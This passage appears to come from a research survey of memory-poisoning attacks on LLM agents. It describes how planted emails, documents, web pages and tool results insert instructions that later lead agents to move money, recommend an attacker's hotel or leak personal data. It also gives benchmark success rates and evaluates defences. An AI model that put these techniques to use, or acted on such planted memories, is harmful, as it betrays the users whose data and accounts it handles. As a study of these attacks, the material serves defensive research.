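*MemoryGraft* (December 2025) poisons an agent's memory through files the agent reads in the course of its job, such as a software project's README, so the attacker doesn't need to talk to the agent. The agent ends up with false records of past successes and imitates them when a similar task comes up.

Web pages can also poison an agent's memory. Zou, Dong and colleagues (April 2026) introduced eTAMP, an attack in which content that a web agent sees on one site contaminates its memory and takes effect in a later session on another site. Promptfoo's attack database entry *Observation Poisons Agent Memory* lists tests with six models on the simulated websites of WebArena and VisualWebArena. The agents kept raw records of what they had seen and done, so the results may not apply to systems like Mem0 that save only short extracted facts.

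*When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) criticizes Zombie Agents, an earlier web-page attack, because it required the agent to store the same content hundreds of times, which simply removing duplicates would prevent.

In *Trojan Hippo Bench* (May 2026), the attacker only has to send an email to plant a memory. The memory stays inactive until the user discusses something sensitive, such as money or health, in a later session, and then leads the agent to send personal information to the attacker. In *When Malicious Instructions Persist* (September 2026), the attacker can publish material that the agent may read, but cannot query the agent or see its output. *Benign Alone, Harmful Together* (2026) describes EvoBreak, an attack that works through several tasks and stored experiences, each of which appears harmless when checked alone.

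These kinds of access can't be ranked from weakest to strongest. *InjecMEM* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) allowed the attacker one interaction with the agent and no access to its memory store. That is far less contact than MINJA needs, but the attacker also had full access to the underlying model's parameters and used them to prepare the planted text.

An attacker who cannot find out which model family an agent uses would probably do much worse than the main results suggest. Text prepared for the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 never worked on the 3- or 14-billion-parameter versions, even when the search returned it. When Tian and colleagues prepared the text on two smaller Qwen models together, it worked on the 14-billion version in 64.2% of the cases where it reached the model. Text prepared jointly for Qwen and Mistral models failed completely on a Llama model, although combining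 separate texts for the Qwen, Mistral and Llama models worked on all three.

### Success given retrieval, and success overall

Tian and colleagues measured whether a planted memory reached the model and whether it then influenced the answer. They filled a memory with conversations from 19 subject areas, added one poisoned interaction, and asked about 50 questions on the attacker's topic. They repeated this with ten random seeds. The main model was Qwen2.5-7B, and the main memory system was MemoryOS, which sorts conversations into short-, mid- and long-term stores.

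Let $R$ mean that the planted record reaches the model, and $A$ that the model gives the attacker's chosen output. The overall, or joint, success rate is

$$P(R \text{ and } A) = P(R) \times P(A \mid R).$$

On MemoryOS, the poisoned record reached the model for 46.5% of questions, and the model gave the attacker's output in 76.6% of those cases, so the attack succeeded on 35.6% of all questions. On MemGPT, the record reached the model for 37.2% of questions, and the model gave the attacker's output in 48.6% of those cases, or 18.1% of all questions.

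The 76.6% rate covers only questions for which the search returned the planted record. It is useful to developers because it shows that this model offers little protection once the record is retrieved. A user who wants to know how many answers on the topic would go wrong needs the 35.6% rate instead.

Even the joint rate depends on how many questions the testers ask. The planted record reached the model for 61.4% of first questions on the topic, 42.6% of the first ten and 35.4% of the first fifty, as newer conversations on the topic competed with it. The 46.5% matches the mean of those three figures. If the conditional rate stayed at 76.6%, the joint rate would be about 47% on the first question and 27% over the first fifty.

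MemoryOS and MemGPT also keep the original text of conversations, including the attacker's exact wording. Tian and colleagues did not test systems that heavily rewrite conversations before saving them, leaving them for future work.

*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, May 2026), a separate study from PersistBench, assumes that a user gives an assistant a document containing planted content. It splits memory poisoning into three steps and measures a rate for each. The insertion rate is the share of runs in which the planted content is saved to memory. The retrieval rate is the share of saved items that the system retrieves in a later session, and the usage rate is the share of retrieved items that influence what the assistant says or does.

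The insertion test paired 700 documents with attackers' goals. Of these, 500 involved influencing the assistant's conversation, such as by creating a false brand preference, and 200 involved making an agent take actions, such as uploading files to the attacker. In the main tests of how models later used planted memories, Pulipaka and colleagues put the memories into the store whether or not the model would have saved them. Otherwise, a model that rarely saved planted content would have produced too few cases to study.

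This makes the main usage figures conditional. According to the abstract, retrieved memories caused the attacker's intended action in 60–89% of evaluations when the later request was on a subject related to the planted memory, and in 6–17% when it was unrelated.

Pulipaka and colleagues also calculated joint rates. The table gives these as percentages for 100 agent-action goals per model, with related later requests and a separate model choosing which memories to retrieve.

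| Model | Saved | Retrieved, if saved | Acted on, if retrieved | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.6 | 83 | 97.6 | 81.5 | 66 |
| GPT-5.5 | 79 | 98.7 | 83.3 | 65 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81 | 90.1 | 86.3 | 63 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65 | 96.9 | 95.2 | 60 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3 | 100 | 100 | 3 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 has the highest usage rate, at 100% (three out of three), but by far the lowest overall rate. When the testers put the memories in place themselves, it acted on 60 out of 100. It was protected in this test almost entirely because it declined to save the planted content, so it would be much more exposed if that content entered memory some other way.

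A smaller check on commercial web interfaces has the same problem, because Pulipaka and colleagues chose its attacks from ones that had already succeeded. ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both saved the planted memory in 24 of 25 attempts. This shows that the attack works on real products, but not how often. In the full insertion test, where Claude controlled its own memory tool, it saved 64.2% of the conversational goals and 6.5% of the agent-action goals.

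The model that manages memory can affect insertion rates as much as the assistant does. Pulipaka and colleagues passed the same conversations to five memory-manager models, and pooled insertion rates ranged from 24.3% with Claude Haiku 4.5 to 63.8% with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Rates also depended on defences. For conversational goals on Kimi-K2.6, an optimised set of safety instructions cut insertion from 95.0% to 6.2%, but an attack adapted to that type of defence raised it again, to 64.6%.

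### What legitimate memories do to an attack

Many attack tests start with an almost empty memory. In the main MINJA experiments, the health-record agent began with four legitimate records and the other agents with none. Ordinary queries did arrive alongside the attack queries, however. Dong and colleagues then varied the number of ordinary queries while holding the number of attack queries fixed. The table shows the percentage of later test queries that produced the attacker's result, averaged over three targets per agent.

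| Agent and data | 25 ordinary queries | 50 | 75 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health records, MIMIC-III | 68.9 | 61.1 | 44.4 | 31.1 |
| Health records, eICU | 95.6 | 87.8 | 82.2 | 88.9 |
| Online shopping | 98.9 | 97.8 | 96.7 | 97.8 |

Ordinary use cut success by more than half on MIMIC-III but had little effect on the other two. Dong and colleagues suggest that MIMIC-III questions are short and similar from one patient to the next, so legitimate records compete more closely with the planted ones. The number of legitimate memories is therefore a poor guide to protection unless the tester also knows how closely they resemble the later request.

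Devarangadi Sunil, Sinha and colleagues tested this more directly in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (January 2026). They ran the MINJA attack on a health-record agent with one pair of patients, trying to make the agent return the second patient's data when asked about the first. The attacker submitted two queries, and the agent retrieved up to three earlier records for each question. They repeated the experiment with 50 versions of the attack.

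With an empty memory, the attack succeeded 62% of the time on GPT-4o-mini and 52.9% on Llama-3.1-8B. When the memory started with six legitimate records, four on general health questions and two on the targeted patient, success fell to 6.7% on GPT-4o-mini and zero on Llama. Doubling the number of attack queries made no significant difference, but retrieving more records helped the attacker. With four attack queries and ten retrieved records, success rose to 38% on GPT-4o-mini and 27.3% on Llama.

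A plausible explanation is that correct records about the same patient took the few available places in the model's input. Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues' evidence does not fully support their conclusion that a hospital system with millions of records would be very hard to attack in this way. Most of those records would concern other patients, and a newly admitted patient might have none. Dong and colleagues found that success on eICU remained near 90% after 100 ordinary queries, none of which concerned the target.

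Several of the study's percentages, including 52.9% and 6.7%, don't correspond to a whole number of successes out of 50, so the exact denominators are unclear. The study also seems to use "injection success" in two senses. The researchers attribute GPT-4o-mini's fall from 100% to 26.7% to planted records not reaching the model's input, which is a retrieval failure, but they treat Llama's rate of almost 100% as evidence that the poison entered memory. The experiment shows that a few relevant records can defeat this attack in one case, but it is less clear at which step they do so.

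The researchers also tested a trust filter as a defence. With GPT-4o-mini, it let no poison into memory, but only because it rejected all 23 candidate entries, including legitimate ones. With Gemini-2.0-Flash, it accepted 82 entries, all with perfect trust scores, and 54 of them were poisoned.

### What a single-session injection test covers

AgentDojo, a benchmark that Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2024, puts hostile instructions in the tool results that an agent reads during a task and checks whether the agent carries them out during that task. This covers an important danger, such as an agent that reads an email and immediately sends money to its author. Because the test is confined to one session, it does not measure whether the instruction would resurface in a later one.

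Agent Security Bench has a wider scope because it covers several kinds of attack, including memory poisoning. Its scores for prompt injection within a task have the same limits as AgentDojo's, so readers need to know which part of the benchmark a result comes from. *MemVenom* (2026) observes that most earlier attacks on agents target the current input, the immediate web environment or the model itself.

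A single-session test can understate or overstate the risk from poisoned memory. An agent may ignore a hostile instruction that its software still saves with the rest of the session, or it may obey immediately but save nothing, so the damage ends with the task. In one of the set-ups that Pulipaka and colleagues tested, the memory manager saw the user's question and the assistant's reply but not the document, so planted content could enter memory only if the assistant repeated some of it. In MemoryDojo, Yang and colleagues follow poisoned tool results across sessions.

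### Which published rates can be compared

The table gives the main results for undefended systems, using overall success rates where they are available.

| Study and date | Attacker's access | Model or system | What the rate counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *PoisonedRAG*, February 2024 | Adds five texts per question to the collection | Question-answering system | Attacks on chosen questions | 90% |
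| *AgentPoison*, July 2024 | Writes to the store; later request contains a trigger | Driving, question-answering and health-record agents | Attacks, averaged for each agent | Over 80%; 62.6% end to end, according to *SMSR* |
| Dong and colleagues, March 2025 | Ordinary queries to a shared memory | GPT-4 and GPT-4o agents | Victim's queries after 10 or 15 attack queries | 76.8% |
| Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues, January 2026 | Two ordinary queries to a shared memory | GPT-4o-mini; Llama-3.1-8B | Later queries about one patient | 62%; 52.9% (empty memory). 6.7%; 0% (six earlier records) |
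| Pulipaka and colleagues, May 2026 | One external document | Five assistants | 100 agent-action goals per model, with related later requests | 3% to 66% |
| Tian and colleagues, August 2026 | One interaction, with access to the model's parameters | Qwen2.5-7B | Later questions on the attacker's topic | 35.6% on MemoryOS; 18.1% on MemGPT |

The attacks in the table were tested under different conditions, so the results column can't be read as a ranking or a trend. The fall from 90% in 2024 to 35.6% in 2026 is no evidence that systems became safer. In PoisonedRAG, the attacker could plant five texts for a question known in advance, while in InjecMEM the attacker had one chance to influence questions across a subject as broad as health.

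Some papers use the same abbreviations for different measures, which makes mistaken comparisons easy. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) counts an attack towards "ASR" when the planted instruction is in memory after the write, and towards "RSR" when it influences a later session. Tian and colleagues use "RSR" for retrieval and versions of "ASR" for the model's final output. Comparing the two papers' "ASR" figures directly would therefore compare instructions saved in memory with final outputs.

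Comparisons within one study are safer, especially when the testers change one condition at a time. The MIMIC-III results are good evidence that ordinary queries weakened MINJA on that agent. Results from Pulipaka and colleagues also support the claim that Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved far fewer harmful action goals than the other models. Each model had its own prompt and memory set-up, but Claude remained comparatively resistant to these goals when the researchers swapped the set-ups. The comparison between MemoryOS and MemGPT is weaker because Tian and colleagues reused text prepared for MemoryOS when testing MemGPT.

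Success rates from different studies are comparable only if they measure the same stage of the attack, use the same kind of denominator, and involve similar access, memory contents and defences. The two MINJA studies are the closest match in the table, since both attacked health-record agents, but their test conditions still differed. Dong and colleagues used 15 attack queries per target and a search that mainly compared meaning, while Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues used two queries and a search that compared text character by character. They also used different models. Both studies found that legitimate records can weaken the attack, but their percentages can't be combined into a single success rate for MINJA.

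## What do tests that follow a poisoned memory across sessions show?

To compare memory systems fairly, testers have to run the same attack and the same tasks on each one. Yang and colleagues did this in MemoryDojo, then followed the planted content through dozens of later tasks. Earlier benchmarks mostly varied the attack and kept the memory system fixed. *AgentLAB* (2026), for example, includes memory poisoning as one of five kinds of attack that unfold over long interactions.

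### One planted observation, 155 runs

MemoryDojo has 155 runs, each a sequence of ordinary tasks such as creating a calendar event, refunding a payment or comparing car rentals. The tasks come from AgentDojo and cover an office workspace, travel, banking and the messaging service Slack. Every task is a separate session, but the agent's memory and its changes to the simulated inbox or bank account carry over.

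Of the runs, 93 each cover a single domain and have 3 to 35 sessions. Another 31 mix the four domains and have 5 to 60 sessions. The last 31 repeat the mixed sequences, but the agent starts with about 48 harmless conversations from LongMemEval in its memory.

The attacker acts only once, adding text to the end of a tool result, usually in the first session. The attacker's goal depends on the domain. In banking, for example, the attacker wants the agent to transfer $10 to a particular account, and in travel, to recommend a particular hotel. After each session, the memory system receives a record of the request, the agent's messages, its tool calls and their results. Yang and colleagues left retrieved memories out of this record because otherwise the software would save every retrieved item again, and the planted text would seem to spread by itself.

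Suppose there are $N$ runs, and run $j$ has $T_j$ sessions, with the text planted in session $t_j$. Let $s_j$ be 1 if a judge model finds the planted content, or a recognisable part of it, in memory after that session. For each later session $t$, let $u_{j,t}$ be 1 if retrieval returns any of it, and $z_{j,t}$ be 1 if the agent carries out the attacker's goal. With $L = \sum_j (T_j - t_j)$ later sessions in total,

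$$\text{insertion rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_j s_j, \qquad \text{retrieval rate} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_j\sum_{t>t_j} u_{j,t},$$

$$\text{later-task rate} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_j\sum_{t>t_j} z_{j,t}, \qquad \text{run-level rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_j \mathbb{1}\Big[\sum_{t>t_j} z_{j,t} \ge 1\Big].$$

Run length affects the later-task rate and the run-level rate differently. A 35-session run contributes 34 tasks to the later-task rate and a 3-session run contributes two, so longer runs dominate that rate. The run-level rate counts each run once, but a longer run gives the attack more chances to succeed.

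### Where the five memory systems differ

In any later session, the planted content either reaches the model ($R$) or does not, and the agent may or may not carry out the attacker's goal ($A$). The later-task rate is therefore

$$P(A) = P(R)\,P(A \mid R) + P(\text{not } R)\,P(A \mid \text{not } R).$$

An agent that has not seen the planted text has no reason to send $10 to a stranger, so the last term should be close to zero. The later-task rate should then be close to the retrieval rate times the rate given retrieval. For A-MEM, 89.84% times 23.39% is about 21.0%, which matches the rate Yang and colleagues report. The table gives the same-domain results in percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna, using planted text not tuned to the memory system. "Immediate" is the share of runs in which the agent carried out the goal in the session where it read the text.

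| System | Immediate | Insertion | Retrieval | Acted on, if retrieved | Later-task | Run-level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 25.27 | 98.92 | 89.84 | 23.39 | 21.02 | 45.70 |
| Memora | 23.12 | 97.85 | 86.18 | 23.65 | 20.38 | 38.71 |
| Letta | 24.19 | 98.92 | 64.88 | 23.59 | 15.30 | 16.67 |
| Mem0 | 20.97 | 60.75 | 56.70 | 13.93 | 7.90 | 14.52 |
| Graphiti | 23.12 | 98.39 | 33.43 | 23.21 | 7.76 | 24.73 |

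A single-session test would have shown little difference between the five systems, whose immediate rates are all between 21% and 25%. The later-task rate on A-MEM, however, is nearly three times that on Graphiti. Almost all of this difference comes from retrieval, because once the planted content had been retrieved, the agent acted on it about 23% of the time on both systems. An insertion test would not have shown the difference either, because both systems stored some form of the text in nearly every run.

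Mem0 has almost the same later-task rate as Graphiti, but for a different reason. It lost the planted content in about four runs out of ten, probably while extracting facts from the session. When the content survived, Mem0 retrieved it in most later sessions. *When Agents Remember Too Much* reports a similar pattern for GhostWriter, an attack on agents whose memory already held a simulated working week. On average, the agents saved the planted content in 98% of attempts. Only Mem0 and ExpeL, which both rewrite material before saving it, fell below 100%.

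Letta and Graphiti show why both the later-task rate and the run-level rate are useful. On Graphiti, the attack succeeded at least once in about a quarter of runs, but in only 7.8% of later tasks. On Letta, it succeeded in fewer runs but in about twice as many later tasks, which suggests that once an attack succeeded, it affected most of the tasks that followed. Letta's always-present core block is a likely cause.

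### What happens when the attacker tunes the text

Yang and colleagues then gave a second model, GPT-5.6-Sol, a description of each memory system and had it rewrite the planted text over several rounds. After each round, they told GPT-5.6-Sol how often the attack had worked in a separate practice environment and where it had failed, for example when the memory software dropped the text. The practice tasks and tool names differed from the benchmark's, so GPT-5.6-Sol could not tailor the text to the benchmark's tasks.

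The table gives later-task rates in percent for the same-domain runs. All four models received the text that GPT-5.6-Sol had tuned against GPT-5.6-Luna.

| System | Luna, original text | Luna, tuned text | GPT-5.4-mini, tuned text | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, tuned text | GLM-5.3-Flash, tuned text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 21.0 | 44.0 | 24.0 | 28.9 | 33.9 |
| Memora | 20.4 | 29.8 | 48.7 | 38.8 | 31.7 |
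| Letta | 15.3 | 46.3 | 4.9 | 35.3 | 15.1 |
| Mem0 | 7.9 | 21.0 | 2.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 |
| Graphiti | 7.8 | 9.3 | 0.3 | 3.1 | 2.1 |

The tuned text worked better on every system, but for different reasons. On Letta, the retrieval rate rose only from 65% to 72%, while the share of retrievals that the agent acted on rose from 24% to 64%. Mem0 kept more of the text when writing it to memory, and the agent also acted on it more often. Graphiti's retrieval rate fell slightly, to 31%, so even a more persuasive text had little effect.

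On Mem0, the tuned attack succeeded immediately in 9.7% of runs, down from 21.0%, while its success rate on later tasks more than doubled. On Graphiti, immediate success fell from 23.1% to 4.3%. A developer who tested only the session with the planted text would therefore have wrongly concluded that the tuned attack was weaker.

The gap was even larger for GPT-5.4-mini on Mem0, which obeyed the planted text immediately in 64.5% of runs but in only 2.0% of later tasks. Graphiti had the lowest later-task rate with all four models, and A-MEM and Memora were consistently among the higher ones, but Letta's rank varied a lot between models. With GLM-5.3-Flash, Letta retrieved planted content in every later session, yet the agent acted on it only 15.1% of the time. Yang and colleagues changed the agent's model and the model that manages its memory together, so these comparisons cannot separate their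 effects. An attacker who tuned the text against GPT-5.4-mini or GLM-5.3-Flash might also succeed more often than these figures suggest.

Timing had an effect too. When Yang and colleagues planted the tuned text halfway through each same-domain run, the later-task rate on Letta fell from 46.3% to 6.7%. On A-MEM it fell only to 31.9%, and on Mem0 it rose slightly, to 25.0%.

### Persistence and propagation

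Planted content can return in a later session because the original entry is still in memory, which Yang and colleagues call persistence. It can also return in an entry that the memory system wrote or revised afterwards, which they call propagation.

For each later session, let $o_{j,t}$ be 1 if retrieval returns an original poisoned entry, and $d_{j,t}$ be 1 if it returns a poisoned descendant. If $N_R$ sessions receive any planted content, then

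$$\text{persistence only} = \frac{1}{N_R}\sum_j\sum_{t>t_j} o_{j,t}(1-d_{j,t}), \qquad \text{propagation only} = \frac{1}{N_R}\sum_j\sum_{t>t_j} (1-o_{j,t})\,d_{j,t},$$

and the remaining sessions, where $o_{j,t}\,d_{j,t} = 1$, receive both.

Depending on the system, 60% to 82% of these sessions involved persistence only with the original text, and 37% to 63% did with the tuned text. On A-MEM with the tuned text, 13.3% of the sessions received only descendants and 49.6% received both descendants and the original entry. If the descendants had already formed, deleting just the original entry would have left poisoned material in up to 63% of the sessions that retrieved any.

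Yang and colleagues suggest that several poisoned entries may reinforce one another by making the instruction look like an established rule. That could explain why propagation and obedience both increased with the tuned text. But obedience also causes propagation, because an agent that follows the instruction saves a new record of doing so. To separate the two effects, testers would have to add or remove descendants while keeping everything else the same.

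### Mixed tasks and a memory with a past

In the mixed-domain runs, the agent often retrieved planted content during tasks outside the attacker's target domain but usually ignored it. On A-MEM, the retrieval rate was 82.0% for tasks in the target domain and 66.0% for other tasks. The agent acted on 27.3% of the retrievals in the target domain and 5.4% of the others, presumably because an instruction to transfer money seems less relevant when the user has asked for a packing list. Outside the target domain, the attack success rate was zero on Graphiti and 6.4% on Letta.

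The attack usually weakened over time. On four of the systems, the later-task rate was lower after the 30th session following the planting than in the first ten. On Letta it stayed at about 15% throughout, which is another sign that the core block keeps an instruction active.

The mixed-domain runs are the baseline for measuring the effect of earlier conversations, because they use the same task sequences as the runs with a history. The table shows each rate in percent, first without the history and then with it.

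| System | Retrieval | Later-task | Run-level |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 69.99 → 37.98 | 8.24 → 4.66 | 46.77 → 31.45 |
| Memora | 74.42 → 44.18 | 8.44 → 5.32 | 60.48 → 45.16 |
| Letta | 55.66 → 7.94 | 14.29 → 0 | 37.90 → 0 |
| Mem0 | 38.02 → 19.38 | 6.43 → 2.58 | 32.26 → 21.77 |
| Graphiti | 13.17 → 5.32 | 2.73 → 1.54 | 25.00 → 12.90 |

Comparing the runs with a history to the same-domain runs would have greatly exaggerated the effect of the history. Even without a history, Letta's later-task rate with tuned text fell from 46.3% in the same-domain runs to 14.3% in the mixed-domain runs.

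On A-MEM and Memora, the history seems to have worked entirely by crowding out the planted content. Retrieval of that content fell by about 30 percentage points, while the agent acted on roughly 12% of retrievals with or without the history. The later-task rate alone can be misleading. On Memora it was only 5.3%, but the attack succeeded at least once in 45.2% of runs.

Letta's zero is harder to interpret. Yang and colleagues suggest that existing memories may affect what the software promotes to the core block and so keep the planted text out, but they did not test this. The attack text was also optimised only against agents with empty memories. An attacker who optimised it against agents with existing memories might succeed, so the result does not show that ordinary use makes Letta safe.

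The history consisted of general conversations, most of them unrelated to the tasks, but it still weakened the attack, as existing legitimate memories did in the health-record study by Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues. A history more relevant to the tasks might have weakened it further, because its entries would have competed more directly with the planted content.

### From a stored rule to a real consequence, and back

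Unlike MemoryDojo, *MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an agent can clean up its memory afterwards. It uses 310 cases from programming and science, daily life and office work. In its introductory example, a supplier document gives payment instructions that are valid only until June 30. An agent saves the payment details but not the expiry date, and on July 13 it sends money to an account that is no longer in use.

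Each case has three stages: write, execute and forget. In the write stage, the agent meets the malicious content during a task and may save it. The testers then make two copies of the poisoned memory, one for each remaining stage. In the execute stage, the agent carries out a normal later task that does not repeat the malicious content. In the forget stage, it gets a general request to check its memory against the current files and correct anything unsafe. Because the two stages use separate copies, the repair attempt cannot affect the attack result.

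Chen and colleagues ran every case once on each of 24 configurations, which combined two agent frameworks (OpenClaw and Hermes), four memory systems and three models. The table gives average pass rates across the configurations.

| Checkpoint | Pass rate | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| The memory accepts a write | 91.1% | All cases |
| The malicious meaning is in memory afterwards | 84.2% | All cases |
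| The agent recalls it in the later task | 76.1% | All cases |
| The agent bases its decision on it | 53.7% | All cases |
| The whole attack succeeds, with a harmful result on record | 50.3% | All cases |
| The repair removes the malicious meaning | 86.3% | Poisoned cases |
| The repair keeps every required legitimate memory | 62.5% | Poisoned cases |
| The repair does both | 56.1% | Poisoned cases |

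Attacks fail most often at the step where the agent decides whether to follow what it has recalled. An attack counts as complete only if a simulated email, web or code-hosting service recorded the harmful result, so an agent's claim that it shared a file is not enough.

Repair failed more often because the agent lost legitimate memories than because it left the malicious one in place. In about 30% of poisoned cases, the agent removed the malicious content but lost something it should have kept. Checking only for removal would have given a success rate of 86% instead of 56%.

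No memory system was safest everywhere. With GPT-5.5 and A-MEM, selective repair succeeded in 93.3% of poisoned cases on OpenClaw but only 24.0% on Hermes. Replacing the built-in memory with Mem0 reduced complete attacks for all three models on OpenClaw, but raised their rate from 34.8% to 48.7% with MiniMax-M3 on Hermes. Knowing the name of a memory product is therefore not enough to tell what the testers measured. For instance, Chen and colleagues configured Mem0 to save submitted text directly, while Yang and colleagues used its fact extraction, which probably explains much of the lower insertion rate in MemoryDojo.

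The 84.2% persistence rate also calls for some caution. In one published case, the write task includes an instruction to commit a particular exception to long-term memory. A high rate under that instruction is weak evidence of how often an agent would save the same exception unprompted. The judge model matched human labels about 91% of the time, but an attack has to pass several checkpoints, so individual errors can add up.

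### Bad lessons from true experiences

The planted text in MemoryDojo contains the attacker's instruction. *MemForm* (Pan, Shao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an agent can also learn the wrong lesson from records that are all true. It has 1,016 cases in which an agent forms a memory under clean conditions and again under poisoned ones, with one part of the process changed each time.

The table illustrates the five kinds of change with a hypothetical agent that has learned it can skip backups on test servers but not on live ones. The last column gives the lowest and highest success rates among six models in the multiple-choice version of the test.

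| What the attacker changes | In the example | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Writes "skip backups" straight into memory | 20.4–90.6% |
| Evidence | Replaces some job records with forged ones | 19.1–78.5% |
| Scope | Leaves only true records from test servers, so the limit is no longer clear | 46.9–71.3% |
| Selection | Controls which true records the agent keeps from a fixed set | 52.4–84.3% |
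| Path | Changes the order in which the agent processes the same records | 37.1–95.1% |

A question counts only if the model answers it correctly both without memory and with the clean memory. This matched control excludes questions the model would have got wrong anyway. Each model's rates therefore cover a different set of questions, so they cannot be used to rank the models. Claude Sonnet 5 had the lowest average rate across the five kinds of change, at 35.2%, and Gemini 3.7 Flash had the highest, at 84.0%.

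The order of the records had a surprisingly large effect. DeepSeek-V4-Flash correctly answered 77.5% of the questions it had gotten right with the clean order when the records came in random order, and 42.1% when they came in the attacker's order. No attacker chose the random order, so part of the problem is that the agent's lessons depend on the order of events even in normal use.

Filters that inspect the text of a memory can do little about this, because none of the individual records is false. On DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Pan and colleagues found that a keyword filter had no effect on the attacks' average success rate of 58.8%, and a judge model reduced it by only 1.3 percentage points. A-MemGuard, a defence for agent memory, reduced it by 8.2 points. Almost all of that reduction was in attacks on order, where success fell from 56.8% to 21.4%, while attacks on selection became slightly more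 successful.

These results show which parts of memory formation are fragile, but not how often attackers could exploit them. Someone who emails an agent does not normally control which past jobs the agent keeps or the order in which it reviews them.

### What filters miss at the point of writing

Many proposed defences check each record before saving it. *MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested such filters on three kinds of attack. The simplest plants one plainly harmful record, such as a false address for a company's software deployments. A split attack spreads the same message over several records that look harmless separately. For example, one record mentions two environments, another describes the new one as faster, and a third gives its address. A dormant attack plants a record that matters only in a certain situation, such as an instruction to copy an outsider on the end-of-month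 financial report.

The benchmark has 1,227 cases and covers ten models and three types of memory store. The table shows how often, in percent, the agent gave the attacker's intended response.

| Defence | Single record | Split | Dormant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.4 | 51.7 | 76.7 |
| Consistency check before saving | 4.8 | 22.5 | 27.8 |
| Judge model before saving | 12.1 | 22.4 | 19.2 |
| Preference for reliable sources at retrieval | 43.7 | 17.0 | 71.8 |
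| Combined checks at writing and retrieval | 3.9 | 11.6 | 14.2 |

Gao and colleagues conclude that checks made when a memory is written have a structural blind spot for split and dormant attacks. Their figures support a weaker claim, that such checks stop these attacks less often. The consistency check stopped about 90% of the single-record attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, compared with 56% of split attacks and 64% of dormant ones. Some dormant records are also suspicious when read alone, such as those about sending a company's financial reports to an unknown address.

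A split attack works only if retrieval returns all of its pieces together. Across the write-time defences, 38.6% of split attacks got into memory but failed because retrieval did not return every piece. When it did return them all, 83.6% of the attacks changed the response. The need to retrieve every piece may explain why preferring reliable sources at retrieval reduced split attacks by two thirds but barely affected the other attacks.

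*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, which introduces the benchmark MPBench, notes that filtering is also difficult because agents write to memory in several ways. An agent may save something because of an instruction in a text, or because it has standing instructions to keep useful information. It may also condense a long session when the context window fills up, or turn a completed task into a reusable procedure.

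An attacker can exploit each of these write channels differently. If the agent condenses its sessions, an attacker can repeat a claim across several documents so that it seems important enough to keep. If the agent writes procedures, an attacker can insert a harmful step into a task that otherwise succeeds. Later runs that finish without an error then appear to confirm the procedure, and the agent may build further steps around the harmful one. Defences against prompt injection mainly check for explicit commands, which a false fact or a plausible record of past work does not contain.

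On OpenClaw and Hermes, the attacks in MPBench got the attacker's content into memory 50.5% of the time on average and influenced a later session 41.1% of the time. Agents that saved and retrieved memories more readily were easier to exploit.

Checking the agent's behaviour one step at a time has a similar weakness. In Homeland Security Newswire's *AI Agents Can Now Remember and Hackers Can “Poison” Their Memories*, a researcher describes a study with Hadis Karimipour of the University of Calgary that tested four kinds of attack (chain poisoning, policy rewriting, backdoor triggers and slow drift) across 2,614 simulated sequences of agent steps. Evaluations that looked only at individual steps could miss backdoor triggers and slow drift until the effects appeared in later interactions. The article gives no detection rates, so it doesn't show how often such evaluations miss these attacks.

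### Repeated attacks and defended agents

MemoryDojo plants one piece of text per run, but a real attacker who can send one email can usually send several. Yang and colleagues leave repeated planting to future work. The split attacks in MemPoison use several records, but these work together towards a single goal, and the test does not follow them through dozens of later tasks.

Yang and colleagues also leave systematic tests of defences for later. Pan and colleagues and Gao and colleagues tested defences, but they measured the answers to particular follow-up questions. Their results cannot show whether a filter would stop an instruction from spreading over 30 tasks, or whether an attacker could get past the filter by tuning the text, as GPT-5.6-Sol tuned text against memory systems without defences.

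MPBench excludes memory stores that several users share, and MemoryDojo gives each run its own memory, so neither benchmark measures whether content planted through one user's agent would affect another user.

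## How are leaks between users and failed deletions tested?

Memory can also do harm with true information, if an agent reveals it to the wrong person or keeps it after the user has asked the agent to delete it. Papers use the word "leakage" for several kinds of disclosure that need different tests, because a system can pass any one of the tests and fail the others. Suppose a clinic's assistant has stored that a patient, Ana, takes an antidepressant. Separate tests could check whether a stranger can get the assistant to reveal whatever it knows, whether someone who already suspects that Ana takes the drug can confirm it, whether a search made for another patient returns Ana's record, and whether the assistant mentions the drug in a letter to Ana's landlord.

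### Extracting records the attacker has never seen

In an extraction test, the attacker tries to get an agent to repeat stored information the attacker does not already have. *MRMMIA* (Chen, Pang and Wang, 2026) cites earlier work in which a carefully written prompt made an agent reveal past user queries from its memory.

Testers can calculate an extraction rate more easily if they plant the secrets themselves. In *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*, a 2026 study from the software company Workday, Chen, Zhang and colleagues planted three random strings in each of 500 chat histories from LongMemEval. The user in the chat described each string, such as "XQ7-VIOLET-3829", as a private session token. The simulated attacker could talk to the agent but could not open the memory store. It asked for the token directly, asked what the agent remembered about the user, or posed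 as a developer and demanded a dump of the data. The extraction rate is the share of planted strings that the agent repeated exactly.

The table compares this rate with the share of ordinary questions about the user that the agent answered correctly. All figures are percentages.

| What the memory stores | Gemma 3 12B: extracted | Gemma 3 12B: correct answers | GPT-4o-mini: extracted | GPT-4o-mini: correct answers |
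|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original messages | 73 | 57 | 70 | 59 |
| Key facts | 29 | 52 | 28 | 54 |
| One sentence per session | 27 | 50 | 2 | 52 |

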